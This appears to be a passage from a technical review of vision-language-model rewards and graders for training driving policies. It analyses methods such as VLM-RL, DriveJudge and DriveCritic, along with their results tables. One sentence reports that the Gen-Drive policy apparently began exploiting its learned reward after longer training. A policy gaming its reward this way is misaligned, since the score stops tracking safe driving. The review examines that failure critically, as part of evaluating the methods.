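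The theorem would hold if one assumption were reversed. If the average penalty in the situations the detector catches is at least as severe as the average across all critical situations, the same argument shows that at least a share ρ of the total penalty remains. Whether this condition is met depends on which situations the detector misses. Huang and colleagues argue that the detector mainly misses borderline cases, and they describe its recall as high without giving a figure. But a child half hidden by a parked car is harder to detect and in more danger than an adult in plain view.

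Keeping the original assumption that R is never negative in critical situations would be worse, because detecting a pedestrian could then only raise the target speed or leave it unchanged.

### Calling the model when the scene is new

*DriveMind* opens its gate for unfamiliar scenes instead of particular objects. CLIP turns each bird's-eye image into a vector v, and the program measures the distance to the nearest vector v′ in a store of earlier ones:

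Δ = min ‖v − v′‖

When the distance Δ exceeds a threshold, SmolVLM-256M, a small generative VLM, writes a new "present" sentence describing the hazard and a new "ideal" sentence describing the desired outcome. These replace the current pair in the contrast reward until the next trigger. The threshold is a high percentile of the distances seen in a warm-up phase, and SmolVLM runs about once every 100 steps.

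This trigger can respond to a car that cuts in, which the object list in *DriveVLM-RL* can't. But it responds to how new a scene is rather than how dangerous, so an empty square could trigger the model, while a gap that closes gradually might never differ enough from the frames just before it to do so. The paper acknowledges that the threshold may miss slowly evolving hazards. How often this happens depends on which vectors are in the store, and the paper describes this inconsistently. It says the store holds the most recent vectors, but also that the store changes only when the model runs. In the second version, a slow change would eventually add up and trigger the model.

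SmolVLM learns to write the sentences from GPT-4o-mini, which supplies a scene overview, a risk assessment, some guidance and a pair of sentences for each training picture. One example pairs "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash" with "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance." This pair is far more specific than any of the ten stock descriptions, but it is less clear that a picture can be scored against it. The second sentence is an instruction, and Baumli and colleagues found that captions worked better than instructions. The accompanying overview mentions a red hatchback and its brake lights, but the paper's bird's-eye images are maps of lanes, vehicles and other objects, which would show neither. SmolVLM also receives only one image, so it can't tell that a car has braked suddenly.

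The main text says the new sentences go back into CLIP's vector space. But according to the appendix, SmolVLM's own text encoder turns them into 512-entry vectors, while CLIP's picture vectors have 2,048 entries. Cosine similarity needs vectors of equal length, so at least one of these descriptions must be incomplete.

Two other parts of the reward do not depend on the new hazard sentence. The first is the safety module, a product of vehicle measurements. The second uses a small network that predicts the next picture vector from the current one and the chosen action, and gives the policy a small reward if the prediction resembles the "ideal" sentence. The paper says the safety module should far outweigh the contrast, but its listed settings give both a weight of 1.0 and the prediction 0.05. The safety module can still dominate because its product can reach 1, while the contrast averaged 0.13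 in CARLA's Town 2.

### Labelling old steps while the car drives on

Even with a gate, the larger model is much slower than the simulator. Huang and colleagues therefore split training into three processes that run side by side:

1. **Driving.** The policy drives without waiting for rewards. The program stores each step with its pictures, a placeholder for the reward and a mark showing that the step is not ready.
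2. **Labelling.** Every ten control steps, a worker takes a batch of unlabelled steps. It runs the detector and CLIP, calls Qwen3-VL where the gate is open, writes the finished reward into the store and marks the step as ready.
3. **Learning.** SAC waits until enough steps have rewards, then updates the policy from batches of labelled steps.

A label that arrives late is still correct, because it depends only on the images and measurements from its own step. The drawback is that the policy learns from older experience, but SAC can handle this.

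Speed remains a limit because Qwen3-VL, which runs on its own graphics processor, labels about one step per second. If the gate opened on 46% of frames in a million steps, describing them all would take more than five days at that rate. The paper reports that the backlog stays within bounds, but not how many stored steps the worker never labels.

In *DriveMind*, a delay could instead make the scene description out of date. A call to SmolVLM takes almost 3 seconds and runs in a background thread so that the car does not have to stop. Everything else takes about 9 milliseconds per step, so the car could take about 300 steps before the new description arrives. The program would then apply it to whatever is in front of the car at that point. For example, it might use a description of a merging car after that car has gone.

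*Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the separate labelling process. Several simulators run at once and send requests to a shared queue. A server groups the requests into small batches and processes each batch when it is full or a short time limit runs out. Each answer includes its simulator and step numbers, so the program can match it to the right moment. A flag records whether an answer has arrived, and the learning algorithm uses the VLM's advice only for steps where it has.

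The generative model in this system, a version of InternVL3-1B trained further on driving data, suggests steering, throttle and brake but doesn't set the reward. In one variant, training pushes the estimated return of the suggested action above that of the action the car took. In another, the policy imitates the suggestion only if the suggestion has a higher estimated return than the policy's own choice. The suggestions usually have less influence as training goes on, so that the policy can improve on them.

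Qu and colleagues returned to CLIP for the reward because a reward must be available at every step. The generative models they tested processed only about 0.4 to 1.3 frames per second, while CLIP provided a reward at nearly 100% of steps. They list outdated feedback from larger models as an unsolved problem.

### Adding what the picture doesn't show

Qu and colleagues also changed the sentences that CLIP uses. A still picture from above doesn't show how fast the car is going or where it is supposed to turn, and the right action depends on both. The simulator has this information, so the program adds it to the text.

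It divides speed into four bands, from stopped to high, and uses six route commands, such as turning left at a junction or following the lane. Combining these with six levels of braking and acceleration and five of steering gives 4 × 6 × 6 × 5 = 720 sentences. Speed and route command are already known at each step, so CLIP compares the picture with only the 30 sentences that fit them. This keeps the other 690 from taking up a share of the probability.

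CLIP's similarities become probabilities P over the 30 actions, using the same kind of formula as Baumli and colleagues. The reward then depends on how far the car's actual action a leads its strongest rival:

m = max(0, P(a) − highest P among clearly different actions)

If braking has a probability of 0.5 and the most probable clearly different action has 0.1, a car that brakes gets a margin of 0.4, while a car that accelerates gets 0. "Braking hard" doesn't count as clearly different from "braking", because CLIP often confuses neighbouring levels. In a test on 20,000 pictures, most of its errors were of this kind, and it rarely mixed up left and right.

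The program compares the margin with its running average μ and standard deviation σ, and adds the result to a hand-written reward:

R = R_basic + λ × clip((m − μ)/σ, −1, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between −1 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the result. Because the average changes as the policy changes, a margin that produced a bonus early in training may produce a deduction later.

This CLIP adapts to the state of the car, but none of its 720 sentences mentions a pedestrian or any other hazard. It can favour braking for a pedestrian only if it has learned to associate pictures of pedestrians with braking. It could have learned this when Qu and colleagues trained it further on about 1.4 million recorded steps, but CARLA's autopilot and another trained policy did the driving in those recordings. The bonus therefore largely measures agreement with two existing driving programs. The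 hand-written reward also already accounts for hazards by lowering the desired speed to zero as the car approaches a detected obstacle.

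## Can a model replace the people who compare and grade driving?

Preference learning trains a network on choices between two clips, so that the chosen clip gets the higher total reward, whereas most of the rewards discussed so far start from a match between a picture and a sentence. Christiano and colleagues paid people to make these choices. A VLM could make far more of them than anyone would pay people to make, provided that its choices are good enough.

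### From a choice to a reward

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the rewards the network gives the steps of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. Suppose R_A is 2 and R_B is 1. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A is then e² / (e² + e) = 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, so a choice with a lower predicted probability changes the network more.

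The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction if the clips are equally long. But when a crash ends the episode, a positive constant rewards the policy for surviving, as in *LORD*, while a negative one can make an early crash worthwhile. The designer has to choose this constant because the comparisons don't determine it.

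Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If a judge picks the safer of two drives 80% of the time, the fitted reward gap between them is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which is smaller than it should be but still favours the safer drive. If the judge always prefers the faster car in fog, the reward will favour speed in fog, and more comparisons from that judge won't correct it. You can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy which kind of mistake it makes.

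### Letting a VLM choose

Wang and colleagues replace the human judge with a VLM in their robotics method, RL-VLM-F. The VLM compares two single pictures rather than two clips. A program draws both at random from the pictures recorded during training and sends them to the VLM with a short goal, such as minimizing the distance between a cube and a hole. The VLM first describes how well each picture meets the goal. The program sends this description back in a second query, and the VLM returns 0 if the first picture is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards the pairs labeled −1 and fits the reward network to the rest. It then recalculates the reward of every stored step.

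The seven test tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to folding cloth, and none involved driving. RL-VLM-F did better than CLIP similarity on all of them. On six, it matched or beat a version trained on choices computed from the simulator's reward function. Asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well than asking it to compare pictures. In a drawer-opening task, the learned score stayed at zero, probably because the VLM gave most pictures a 0.

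The labels were more often right than wrong on every task, but when the two pictures showed similar progress, the VLM made more mistakes or reported no difference. This is a problem for driving because a planner that is already competent mostly produces similar paths, and a difference of half a metre can make one path good and another bad.

Single pictures also suit robot tasks better than traffic, where motion matters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks where one picture, or a sequence of them, shows success. They also warn that the reward and the policy may inherit the VLM's biases, and suggest examining the policy before any safety-critical use.

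In later robotics work, *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applied the same labelling procedure to a fixed set of recorded data. *Preference VLM* (2025) returned to human feedback, using it to fine-tune the model because CLIP-style similarity only partly followed an expert's progress through a manipulation task.

### Preference labels in driving

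Few researchers have trained a driving planner on a VLM's preferences. *Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) did so using nuPlan, a collection of recorded real drives with a simulator for testing planners. For each scene, a generative model proposed 32 plans for the next five seconds, and a labelling program compared pairs of them. The program first checked by rule whether either plan crashed or left the road. If that didn't decide between them, GPT-4o compared them using the front camera picture, an overhead drawing of each plan, and the planned positions and speeds.

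Fifty comparisons in each of 5,000 scenes produced 250,000 choices. The paper doesn't report how many of these GPT-4o made or how often people would have agreed with it. GPT-4o had to give its verdict before its justification, the reverse of the order in RL-VLM-F. In the one example shown, it chose the plan with more steering and cited its "agile responsiveness to traffic conditions", but the justification as printed doesn't identify any vehicle the plan had to avoid.

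A reward network was trained on these choices and then used to guide reinforcement learning. The table shows results from planning tests in which other traffic didn't react to the car. The PDM score is a rule-based measure of collisions, road-keeping, progress and comfort.

| Planner, one plan per step | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.916 | 0.844 |
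| Trained on the PDM score | 0.855 | 0.946 | 0.866 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.901 |

Higher is better in every column. The learned reward scored higher overall than the rule-based one because the car made more progress, although its collision score was slightly lower. This fits how the labels were made, since rules had already handled the obvious crashes and GPT-4o mostly chose between plans without them.

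The gain also depended on stopping early. When the planner chose among several plans, its score was 0.875 after 1,000 training steps but 0.812 after 2,000, below the 0.851 it scored without reinforcement learning. Huang, Weng and colleagues suggest that the policy had begun to exploit the reward. They chose 1,000 steps using the same benchmark on which they report their main result, so that result is probably somewhat inflated.

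Xu and colleagues skipped the reward network. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a wide camera view at five moments one second apart, an overhead drawing of each of the 12 candidate paths, the car's speed and its route. It works through the scene, the important objects and the risks before choosing a path. Each choice yields 11 pairs, with the chosen path w beating each rejected path l. The loss for one pair is

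loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), π is the probability that the network being trained gives to a path, and π_ref is the probability under the original network. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training makes the chosen path more likely relative to the original network and the rejected ones less likely. The constant β controls how far the new network may move away from the old one.

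Human ratings provide a check on Gemini's choices. For every scene in the test data, people scored three paths from 0 to 10, and a predicted path receives a score based on which of these it matches. The paths Gemini chose averaged 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the paths the original network ranked most likely. The paper calls Gemini's choices a high-quality proxy for human preference, but a 0.07-point improvement is weak evidence for that.

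| Training | Human-based score | Average distance from the preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original network | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's choices only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the path people rated highest | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then people's preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on Gemini's choices alone produced about a quarter of the improvement that came from copying people's favourite paths, and the planned paths moved farther from those favourites. Gemini's choices were most useful after the network had learned from people. The last row has a higher score than the one above it, but Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and people supplied three, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini's individual judgements were better.

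### Models trained to grade driving

General-purpose VLMs are not the only candidates. Several groups have trained one specifically to grade paths, usually because they were dissatisfied with rule-based scores. The PDM score, for example, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying within the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each is at most 1, and crashing or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. An extended version, EPDMS, adds driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a second comfort measure.

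*DriveCritic* shows that trained human drivers averaged an EPDMS score of 0.90 on one set of recordings, losing points mainly for progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping rule fails any car that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped van. A VLM might recognize that the van is a good reason to move away from the lane centre.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by having the VLM decide which rules apply. Chen and colleagues address a different problem, which is that rule-based scores need exact positions for every car and lane. Their model, DriveReward-1B, is meant to estimate the scores from camera images that lack these annotations.

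| | *DriveCritic* | *DriveJudge* | *DriveReward* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 2 or 8 billion | InternVL3, 1 billion |
| Input | Three front cameras at one moment, overhead maps with two paths, speed, acceleration, route command, rule scores for progress and lane keeping | Front camera and overhead view at four moments, with one path drawn in | Front camera, speed, acceleration, route command, coordinates of one path |
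| Output | Reasoning, then path A or B | "Useful" or "Questionable" for each of seven rules | Reasoning, then seven scores |
| Source of training labels | Assumption that the human driver's path is better, or GPT-5 | People's yes-or-no judgements, then *DriveCritic*'s pairs | Rules for six scores, Qwen3.5 for legality |
| Source of test labels | The paper's main author | People's judgements, and *DriveCritic*'s pairs | The same rules and Qwen3.5 |

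In *DriveJudge*, ordinary code calculates the seven rule scores s, and the VLM's answers switch each rule on (g = 1) or off (g = 0):

S = Π (g·s + 1 − g) × Σ g·w·s / Σ g·w

The product covers collisions, the drivable area and driving direction. The average, weighted by w, covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass a stopped truck, scoring 0 for lane keeping and 1 for everything else. With equal weights, its grade would be 0.75. If the VLM marks lane keeping as questionable, the grade rises to 1.

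The same switch could also make the score miss a crash. If g is 0 for the collision rule, the rule's factor is 1 even when the car hits something. The prompt tells the VLM that collision checks should always count, but neither the formula nor the training procedure enforces this. The training procedure labels a rule as irrelevant whenever that rule gives a low score to driving that people called reasonable. Always keeping the collision rule on would be a simple fix.

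None of the seven rules covers traffic lights. The paper lists driving straight through a red light as an example of unreasonable driving, but the formula gives a car that does this a full score if it breaks no other rule. The VLM can't add a rule for traffic lights because it can only switch existing rules off.

### How often do the graders agree with people?

On 1,166 test pairs, *DriveCritic* picked the same path as the human annotator 76.0% of the time. GPT-5 without special training did so 55.2% of the time, a trained image classifier 64.8% and EPDMS 41.4%. EPDMS scored low partly because the researchers picked the pairs by looking for situations in which its rules misjudge human driving.

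The 76.0% also needs a baseline. Each pair contains the path a human driver took and an alternative from a library of paths. The annotator preferred the human path in 608 of the 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, and in 304 of the 503 that differed only in progress. A grader that could recognize the human path and always chose it would therefore have agreed with the annotator on 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%, without judging the driving. *DriveCritic*'s input doesn't identify the human path, but its training rewarded recognizing it, because every training label of the lane-keeping type favoured the human path.

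The model's answers also depend on the order in which it sees the paths. Swapping paths A and B left accuracy about the same, at 76.5%, but changed the model's preference on 18.2% of pairs.

Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs from this test, about a quarter, because they saw no clear preference in them. On the remaining 862 pairs, they report 82.8% for *DriveJudge* and 76.3% for *DriveCritic*. Always choosing the path closest to the recorded human drive scored 70.5% on the same pairs.

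*DriveCritic*'s annotator, an author with more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, had already discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. The paper didn't measure agreement between annotators. But if a second group of specialists finds a quarter of the remaining pairs ambiguous, the labels probably partly reflect one person's taste, and 100% agreement with them would not be a sensible goal.

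*DriveJudge* also has a broader test. Annotators watched recordings of human driving that had scored poorly on the rules and judged whether the behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. They labelled 33,577 two-second windows, of which 1,083 formed the test set. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

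| Grader | AUC | Average precision in finding unreasonable driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% | 26.3% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 26.3% |
| *DriveJudge*, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% | 59.0% |

Average precision is high when the windows a grader ranks as worst are the ones people rejected. *DriveJudge* is clearly the best grader here, although it still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. Much of the improvement comes from computing the geometry in code. A VLM trained to grade the driving directly had an AUC of 68.7%, compared with 78.0% for the 2-billion-parameter *DriveJudge*.

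Sun and colleagues also graded eight existing planner models, and all of them scored higher than under EPDMS. The best planner's score rose from 0.865 to 0.924. The researchers suggest that rule-based scores underestimate modern planners. They may be right, but when the VLM switches off rules that a planner has broken, the planner's grade rises by design, even if the VLM was wrong to switch them off.

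### Written reasoning and a sense of space

DriveReward-1B, which has no such division of labour, has to estimate from camera images whether a path would hit something or leave the road. Chen and colleagues added two aids for this.

DriveReward-1B writes an explanation before it gives any scores. Its training examples come from Qwen3.5, a larger VLM with 35 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 is given the rule-based scores and pictures in which a program has marked collision points and places where the path leaves the road. DriveReward-1B learns to produce similar explanations and scores from unmarked pictures. In *DriveCritic*'s first training stage, GPT-5 similarly explains answers it has been given, so both trained models learn to justify verdicts reached by other means.

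The other aid is geometric grounding. Besides text, DriveReward-1B produces a set of numbers meant to describe the three-dimensional layout of the scene. A small network converts them into the format of VGGT, a separate model that reconstructs geometry from images, and training reduces the squared difference between the result and VGGT's output. Learning where surfaces and edges lie is meant to help the model detect when a path crosses the edge of the road.

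Chen and colleagues tested both aids by leaving them out. The figures are agreement with the labels on 5,000 samples, except for progress, which is measured by average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Collisions | Drivable area | Legality | Progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.6% | 81.2% | 97.6% | 0.23 |
| Without written reasoning | 71.3% | 73.6% | – | 0.42 |
| Without geometric grounding | 79.0% | 80.9% | 97.2% | 0.25 |

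The reasoning makes a large difference. The grounding, which is mainly meant to help judge the drivable area, improves that judgement by only 0.36 percentage points (18 of 5,000 samples), which could be chance. It improves the collision judgement slightly more. Even the complete model is wrong about one path in five on each question, and the paper doesn't report how many of these errors are missed crashes rather than false alarms.

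The 97.6% for legality measures how often DriveReward-1B matches Qwen3.5, which alone labelled the paths that ran a red light or crossed a solid line. High agreement was also easier to reach because most paths in the data were legal. Before any training on this data, two small Qwen3.5 models matched the legality labels on 79% and 81% of samples, while the InternVL3 and Qwen3 models reached 59% to 74%. The small Qwen3.5 models may apply traffic rules more accurately, or they may share the labelling model's tendencies.

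### Training a planner on the grades

*DriveCritic* and *DriveJudge* both leave training a planner to future work. Chen and colleagues trained three planners, using the PDM score calculated from DriveReward-1B's estimates as the reward. On recorded drives, the true PDM score of a 2-billion-parameter planner rose from 80.8 to 82.2 out of 100, and that of an 8-billion-parameter planner rose from 85.6 to 86.8. Training on the rule-based score itself raised the two planners' scores to 83.3 and 87.9, so the estimated reward produced about half as much improvement. The third planner improved from 89.1 to 90.7.

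A harder test took place in CARLA, where the planner's actions affect what happens next. DriveReward-1B had learned only from real-world recordings.

| Reward for the planner | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Estimated by DriveReward-1B | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based, plus estimated legality and command following | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

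This is good evidence that such grades can improve a planner, even in a simulator that looks different from the training data. The best result came from using the VLM for what the rules leave out and calculating the rest exactly. Comfort, which has a small weight in the PDM formula, fell sharply under all three rewards. It fell least under the estimated one, so the VLM's errors are probably not the cause.

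DriveReward-1B was less useful for choosing among finished plans. When another planner proposed four paths, always choosing the best one would have raised the planner's PDM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward-1B's choices raised it only to 90.5. As in *Gen-Drive*, the learned model favoured progress, which rose from 84.4 to 87.1 while the scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision all fell slightly.

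A reward can be learned without VLM feedback. In *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025), a smaller network learns to predict a simulator's rule-based scores from camera images and planned paths, and its predictions then serve as the reward.

### Where the people went

None of these systems needs a person to judge each new drive, but people still supply much of what the grading models learn. *DriveJudge* is the clearest example. Its annotators assessed 10,732 recorded segments and briefly justified each answer, making more judgements than Christiano and colleagues' contractors did for any single task.

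In *DriveCritic*, one researcher's preferences became the test labels and also shaped the training labels. GPT-5 labelled the training pairs that differed only in progress, using instructions drawn from that researcher's guidelines, and its labels matched the researcher's on 82% of such pairs. With a more general prompt, GPT-5 matched the researcher's labels on 55.2% of the whole test set. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but they suggest that much of the agreement came from telling the model what the researcher looks for.

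Chen and colleagues used no human raters, but their grades still depend on human choices. Engineers decided what counts as a collision and how much progress is worth, and a path counts as following its command only if it ends close to where the human driver went. A mistake in these choices is harder to notice than a wrong label because it affects every grade in the same direction.

### Agreement is not the same as judging danger

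The pairs of paths in *DriveCritic* leave out the cases that matter most for safety. Every path has a perfect score on everything except lane keeping and progress, so according to the scoring rules, no path hits anything, leaves the road or runs a red light. Choosing well between them takes a sense of what is normal and considerate, and a grader could judge all 1,166 pairs correctly but still fail to recognize an approaching crash.

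*DriveJudge*'s test includes bad driving, such as creeping too close to pedestrians. But it groups safety failures with uncomfortable driving and poor progress, so its results don't show how many of the dangerous windows the model caught. Plain accuracy would be even less informative, because 76.7% of the test windows were reasonable and a grader that approved everything would therefore score 76.7%. GPT-5.4 had almost exactly that accuracy at its best setting, though its ranking of good and bad driving was no better than chance. Approving everything would score even higher on ordinary roads, where dangerous moments are much rarer.

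People's judgements are also an imperfect standard for danger. The annotators assessed recorded drives, and a car that follows too closely usually doesn't crash. Whether a gap was safe depends on what would have happened if the car ahead had braked, which the recording doesn't show. Simulators can calculate such outcomes, and DriveReward-1B's collision score comes closest to a test against them. But the labels for that score still depend on assumptions about how other traffic would have moved.

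## Do policies trained on these rewards drive better?

A reward can misjudge some scenes and still train a good driver, so the direct test is how well the trained policy drives. In CARLA traffic that contained only cars, a policy trained with a CLIP reward did better than policies trained with any other reward its developers tried. When a team that included some of the same developers added pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, that policy's success rate fell by more than half, and a policy trained with one hand-written reward did better. A newer version that used a generative VLM did best again, but only narrowly, and not in unfamiliar towns.

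The CARLA rewards also contain hand-written terms, so a good result doesn't by itself show that the VLM helped. The clearest test is to train the same policy with and without the VLM. Two early studies in highway-env, a simpler simulator, came close to doing this.

### Training with and without the VLM

Ye and colleagues trained *LORD* on a four-lane road and tested it there and on two busier five-lane roads. They compared *LORD* with a policy trained on a constant reward for surviving and with GRAD, an existing method that rewards both survival and speed. A drive succeeded if the car went 30 steps without a collision. The table shows how many of each policy's 17 test drives per road succeeded.

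| Reward | Training traffic | Denser | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision sentence, image version | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Collision sentence, video version | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Collision sentence, text version | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Safe-driving sentence, image version | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe-driving sentence, video version | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Safe-driving sentence, text version | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Constant | 17 | 15 | 9 |
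| Survival and speed (GRAD) | 16 | 15 | 10 |

Policies trained with the collision sentence did little better than those trained with the constant reward, which uses no vision-language model. The only sizeable gap was in the densest traffic, where the video version succeeded in 14 of 17 drives and the constant reward in 9 of 17. With so few drives, that could be chance. In the same traffic, two of the three safe-driving versions did worse than the constant reward.

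The collision sentence had some effect on progress. In the training traffic, where both policies survived every drive, the image version covered 694 metres and the constant-reward policy covered 610. GRAD covered 930 metres. When Ye and colleagues added a speed reward to the text version, it covered 926 metres but collided once in 17 drives, as GRAD did.

In *CLIP-RLDrive*, Doroudian and Taghavifar trained two algorithms for only 8,000 steps, with and without CLIP's bonus. They then tested each policy on 100 left turns at the crossroads, with one, three or six other vehicles at the start.

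| Policy | Success with 1 / 3 / 6 vehicles | Collisions | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 70% / 56% / 50% | 30% / 44% / 50% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| DQN with CLIP | 96% / 84% / 72% | 4% / 16% / 28% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| PPO | 78% / 60% / 56% | 22% / 40% / 44% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| PPO with CLIP | 38% / 38% / 26% | 8% / 20% / 26% | 54% / 42% / 48% |

Adding the CLIP bonus raised DQN's success rate by 26 percentage points, to 96%, but cut PPO's by 40, to 38%. Comparing each policy with its plain algorithm is more informative than the abstract's contrast between 96% and 38%, since both of those policies used CLIP. PPO with CLIP crashed less often than plain PPO, but about half its drives ran out of time. Its speed fluctuated, and it often failed to slow down when CLIP's output indicated that it should. Lack of training doesn't fully explain PPO's lower success with CLIP, because plain PPO reached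 78% after the same 8,000 steps. The paper doesn't report how results varied across repeated training runs, so part of the difference could come from one lucky or unlucky run.

### The first CARLA test

Huang and colleagues compared *VLM-RL* with 13 other reward set-ups. They trained every policy in Town 2 for one million steps, did this three times with different random seeds, and tested the best saved version from each run.

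| Reward | How it was made | Success rate | Spread across runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLM-RL* | CLIP and vehicle measurements | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Revolve | Code from a language model, with human feedback | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| ChatScene-SAC | Hand-written, favours smooth driving | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| *LORD* with a speed reward | CLIP and speed | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Chen-SAC | Hand-written, balances speed, collisions and lane keeping | 0.08 | 0.08 |

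The four rewards based on CLIP similarity without vehicle measurements, including the original *LORD*, had no successes because their agents barely moved.

Revolve's averages and large spreads for success, distance and collision speed are all consistent with two runs that reached every destination without a crash and a third that reached half of them. If so, two of Revolve's three policies did slightly better than the average *VLM-RL* policy. *VLM-RL*'s advantage would then be more reliable training, but three runs are few for judging reliability.

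The two main gains the paper reports, 104.6% more completed routes and 10.5% fewer collisions, are relative to different baselines. Both come from the end of training, when an episode could include several routes.

| Baseline | Routes per episode | Collision rate | *VLM-RL*'s gain in routes | *VLM-RL*'s cut in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LORD* with a speed reward | 2.15 | 0.92 | 105% | 26% |
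| Revolve | 1.9 | 0.76 | 132% | 10.5% |
| ChatScene-SAC | 2.0 | 0.88 | 120% | 23% |

*VLM-RL* completed 4.4 routes per episode with a collision rate of 0.68. The baseline for routes is *LORD* plus speed, and the baseline for collisions is Revolve. Using two baselines is confusing, but it doesn't flatter *VLM-RL*. Each is the closest rival on its measure among the policies that drove reasonably far, so using either one for both measures would have made one of the gains look larger.

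Even so, a collision rate of 0.68 means about two in three training episodes contained a crash. The test results look much better partly because the routes were shorter and the researchers chose the best version from each run. The study also left out traffic lights, so a success doesn't mean the car obeyed them.

### One sentence or two?

Huang and colleagues tested the contrast between the two language goals by training policies with only one of them while keeping the vehicle measurements. Success was 0.75 with only the clear-road sentence and 0.77 with only the collision sentence, compared with 0.93 with both. During training, the single-sentence policies completed about three routes per episode, compared with 4.4 for the policy trained with both.

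This is some of the best evidence that the content of the VLM score matters, since all three policies had the same lane and heading terms. But the researchers' own drawing of the overhead map improved the result about as much as the second sentence did. When they gave the policy CARLA's built-in map instead, success fell to 0.78.

*LORD* uses a collision sentence without the vehicle measurements, and its policy never reached a destination in this test. The collision-only policy, trained with a very similar sentence and those measurements, scored 0.77. Most of the improvement from *LORD* to *VLM-RL* therefore came from the formula around the CLIP score, and *VLM-RL*'s second sentence added the remaining 0.16.

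### The re-test with pedestrians and cyclists

For *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues made Town 2 much harder by adding 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars. They retrained all the baselines from scratch, again with three seeds, and tested them on ten routes.

A collision ends a drive, so the average number of collisions per drive equals the share of drives that ended in a collision. Subtracting the success and collision rates from 100% gives the share that ended because the car got stuck or strayed too far from its lane.

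| Reward | Reached destination | Collided | Stuck or out of lane | Collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 57% | 20% | 23% | 1.75 km/h |
| Chen-SAC | 50% | 50% | 0% | 16.04 km/h |
| *VLM-RL* | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10.09 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 60% | 0% | 6.05 km/h |
| Revolve | 40% | 60% | 0% | 10.33 km/h |

The policy trained with the hand-written Chen-SAC reward reached more destinations than the *VLM-RL* policy, but it crashed five times as often and at higher speed. Most of the *VLM-RL* policy's failures did not involve a collision. Which policy drove better depends on how much worse a crash is than failing to arrive.

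*DriveVLM-RL* had the highest success rate. It reached more destinations than *VLM-RL* because fewer drives ended with the car stuck or out of its lane, even though it crashed twice as often. This is surprising because the system's new part describes hazards.

The differences in success are also small in absolute terms. If each policy drove each route once, *DriveVLM-RL* reached 17 of 30 destinations, Chen-SAC 15 and *VLM-RL* 12, and gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

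The lower collision speed is the more impressive result, but it is based on few crashes, about six for *DriveVLM-RL* and three for *VLM-RL*. The average of 1.75 km/h has a standard deviation of 3.02. Collision speeds can't be negative, so three runs can produce these figures only if two have values of almost zero and the third about 5.2 km/h. A zero may mean that a run had no collisions.

### Unfamiliar towns and different traffic

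If a VLM brings general knowledge about danger, policies trained on its feedback should do relatively well in new places. The first study seemed to confirm this. Huang and colleagues took policies trained in Town 2 and tested them in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5, where *VLM-RL*'s success rates were 1.00, 0.87, 0.70 and 0.87. Its average was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for ChatScene-SAC and 0.55 for Revolve. In Town 4, which has the longest routes, *VLM-RL* only tied with ChatScene-SAC.

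In the re-test, nearly every drive in the same four towns failed.

| Reward | Average success | Collided | Average collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 14.3% | 33% | 10.84 km/h |
| *VLM-RL* | 6.8% | 22% | 11.04 km/h |
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 5.8% | 28% | 4.93 km/h |

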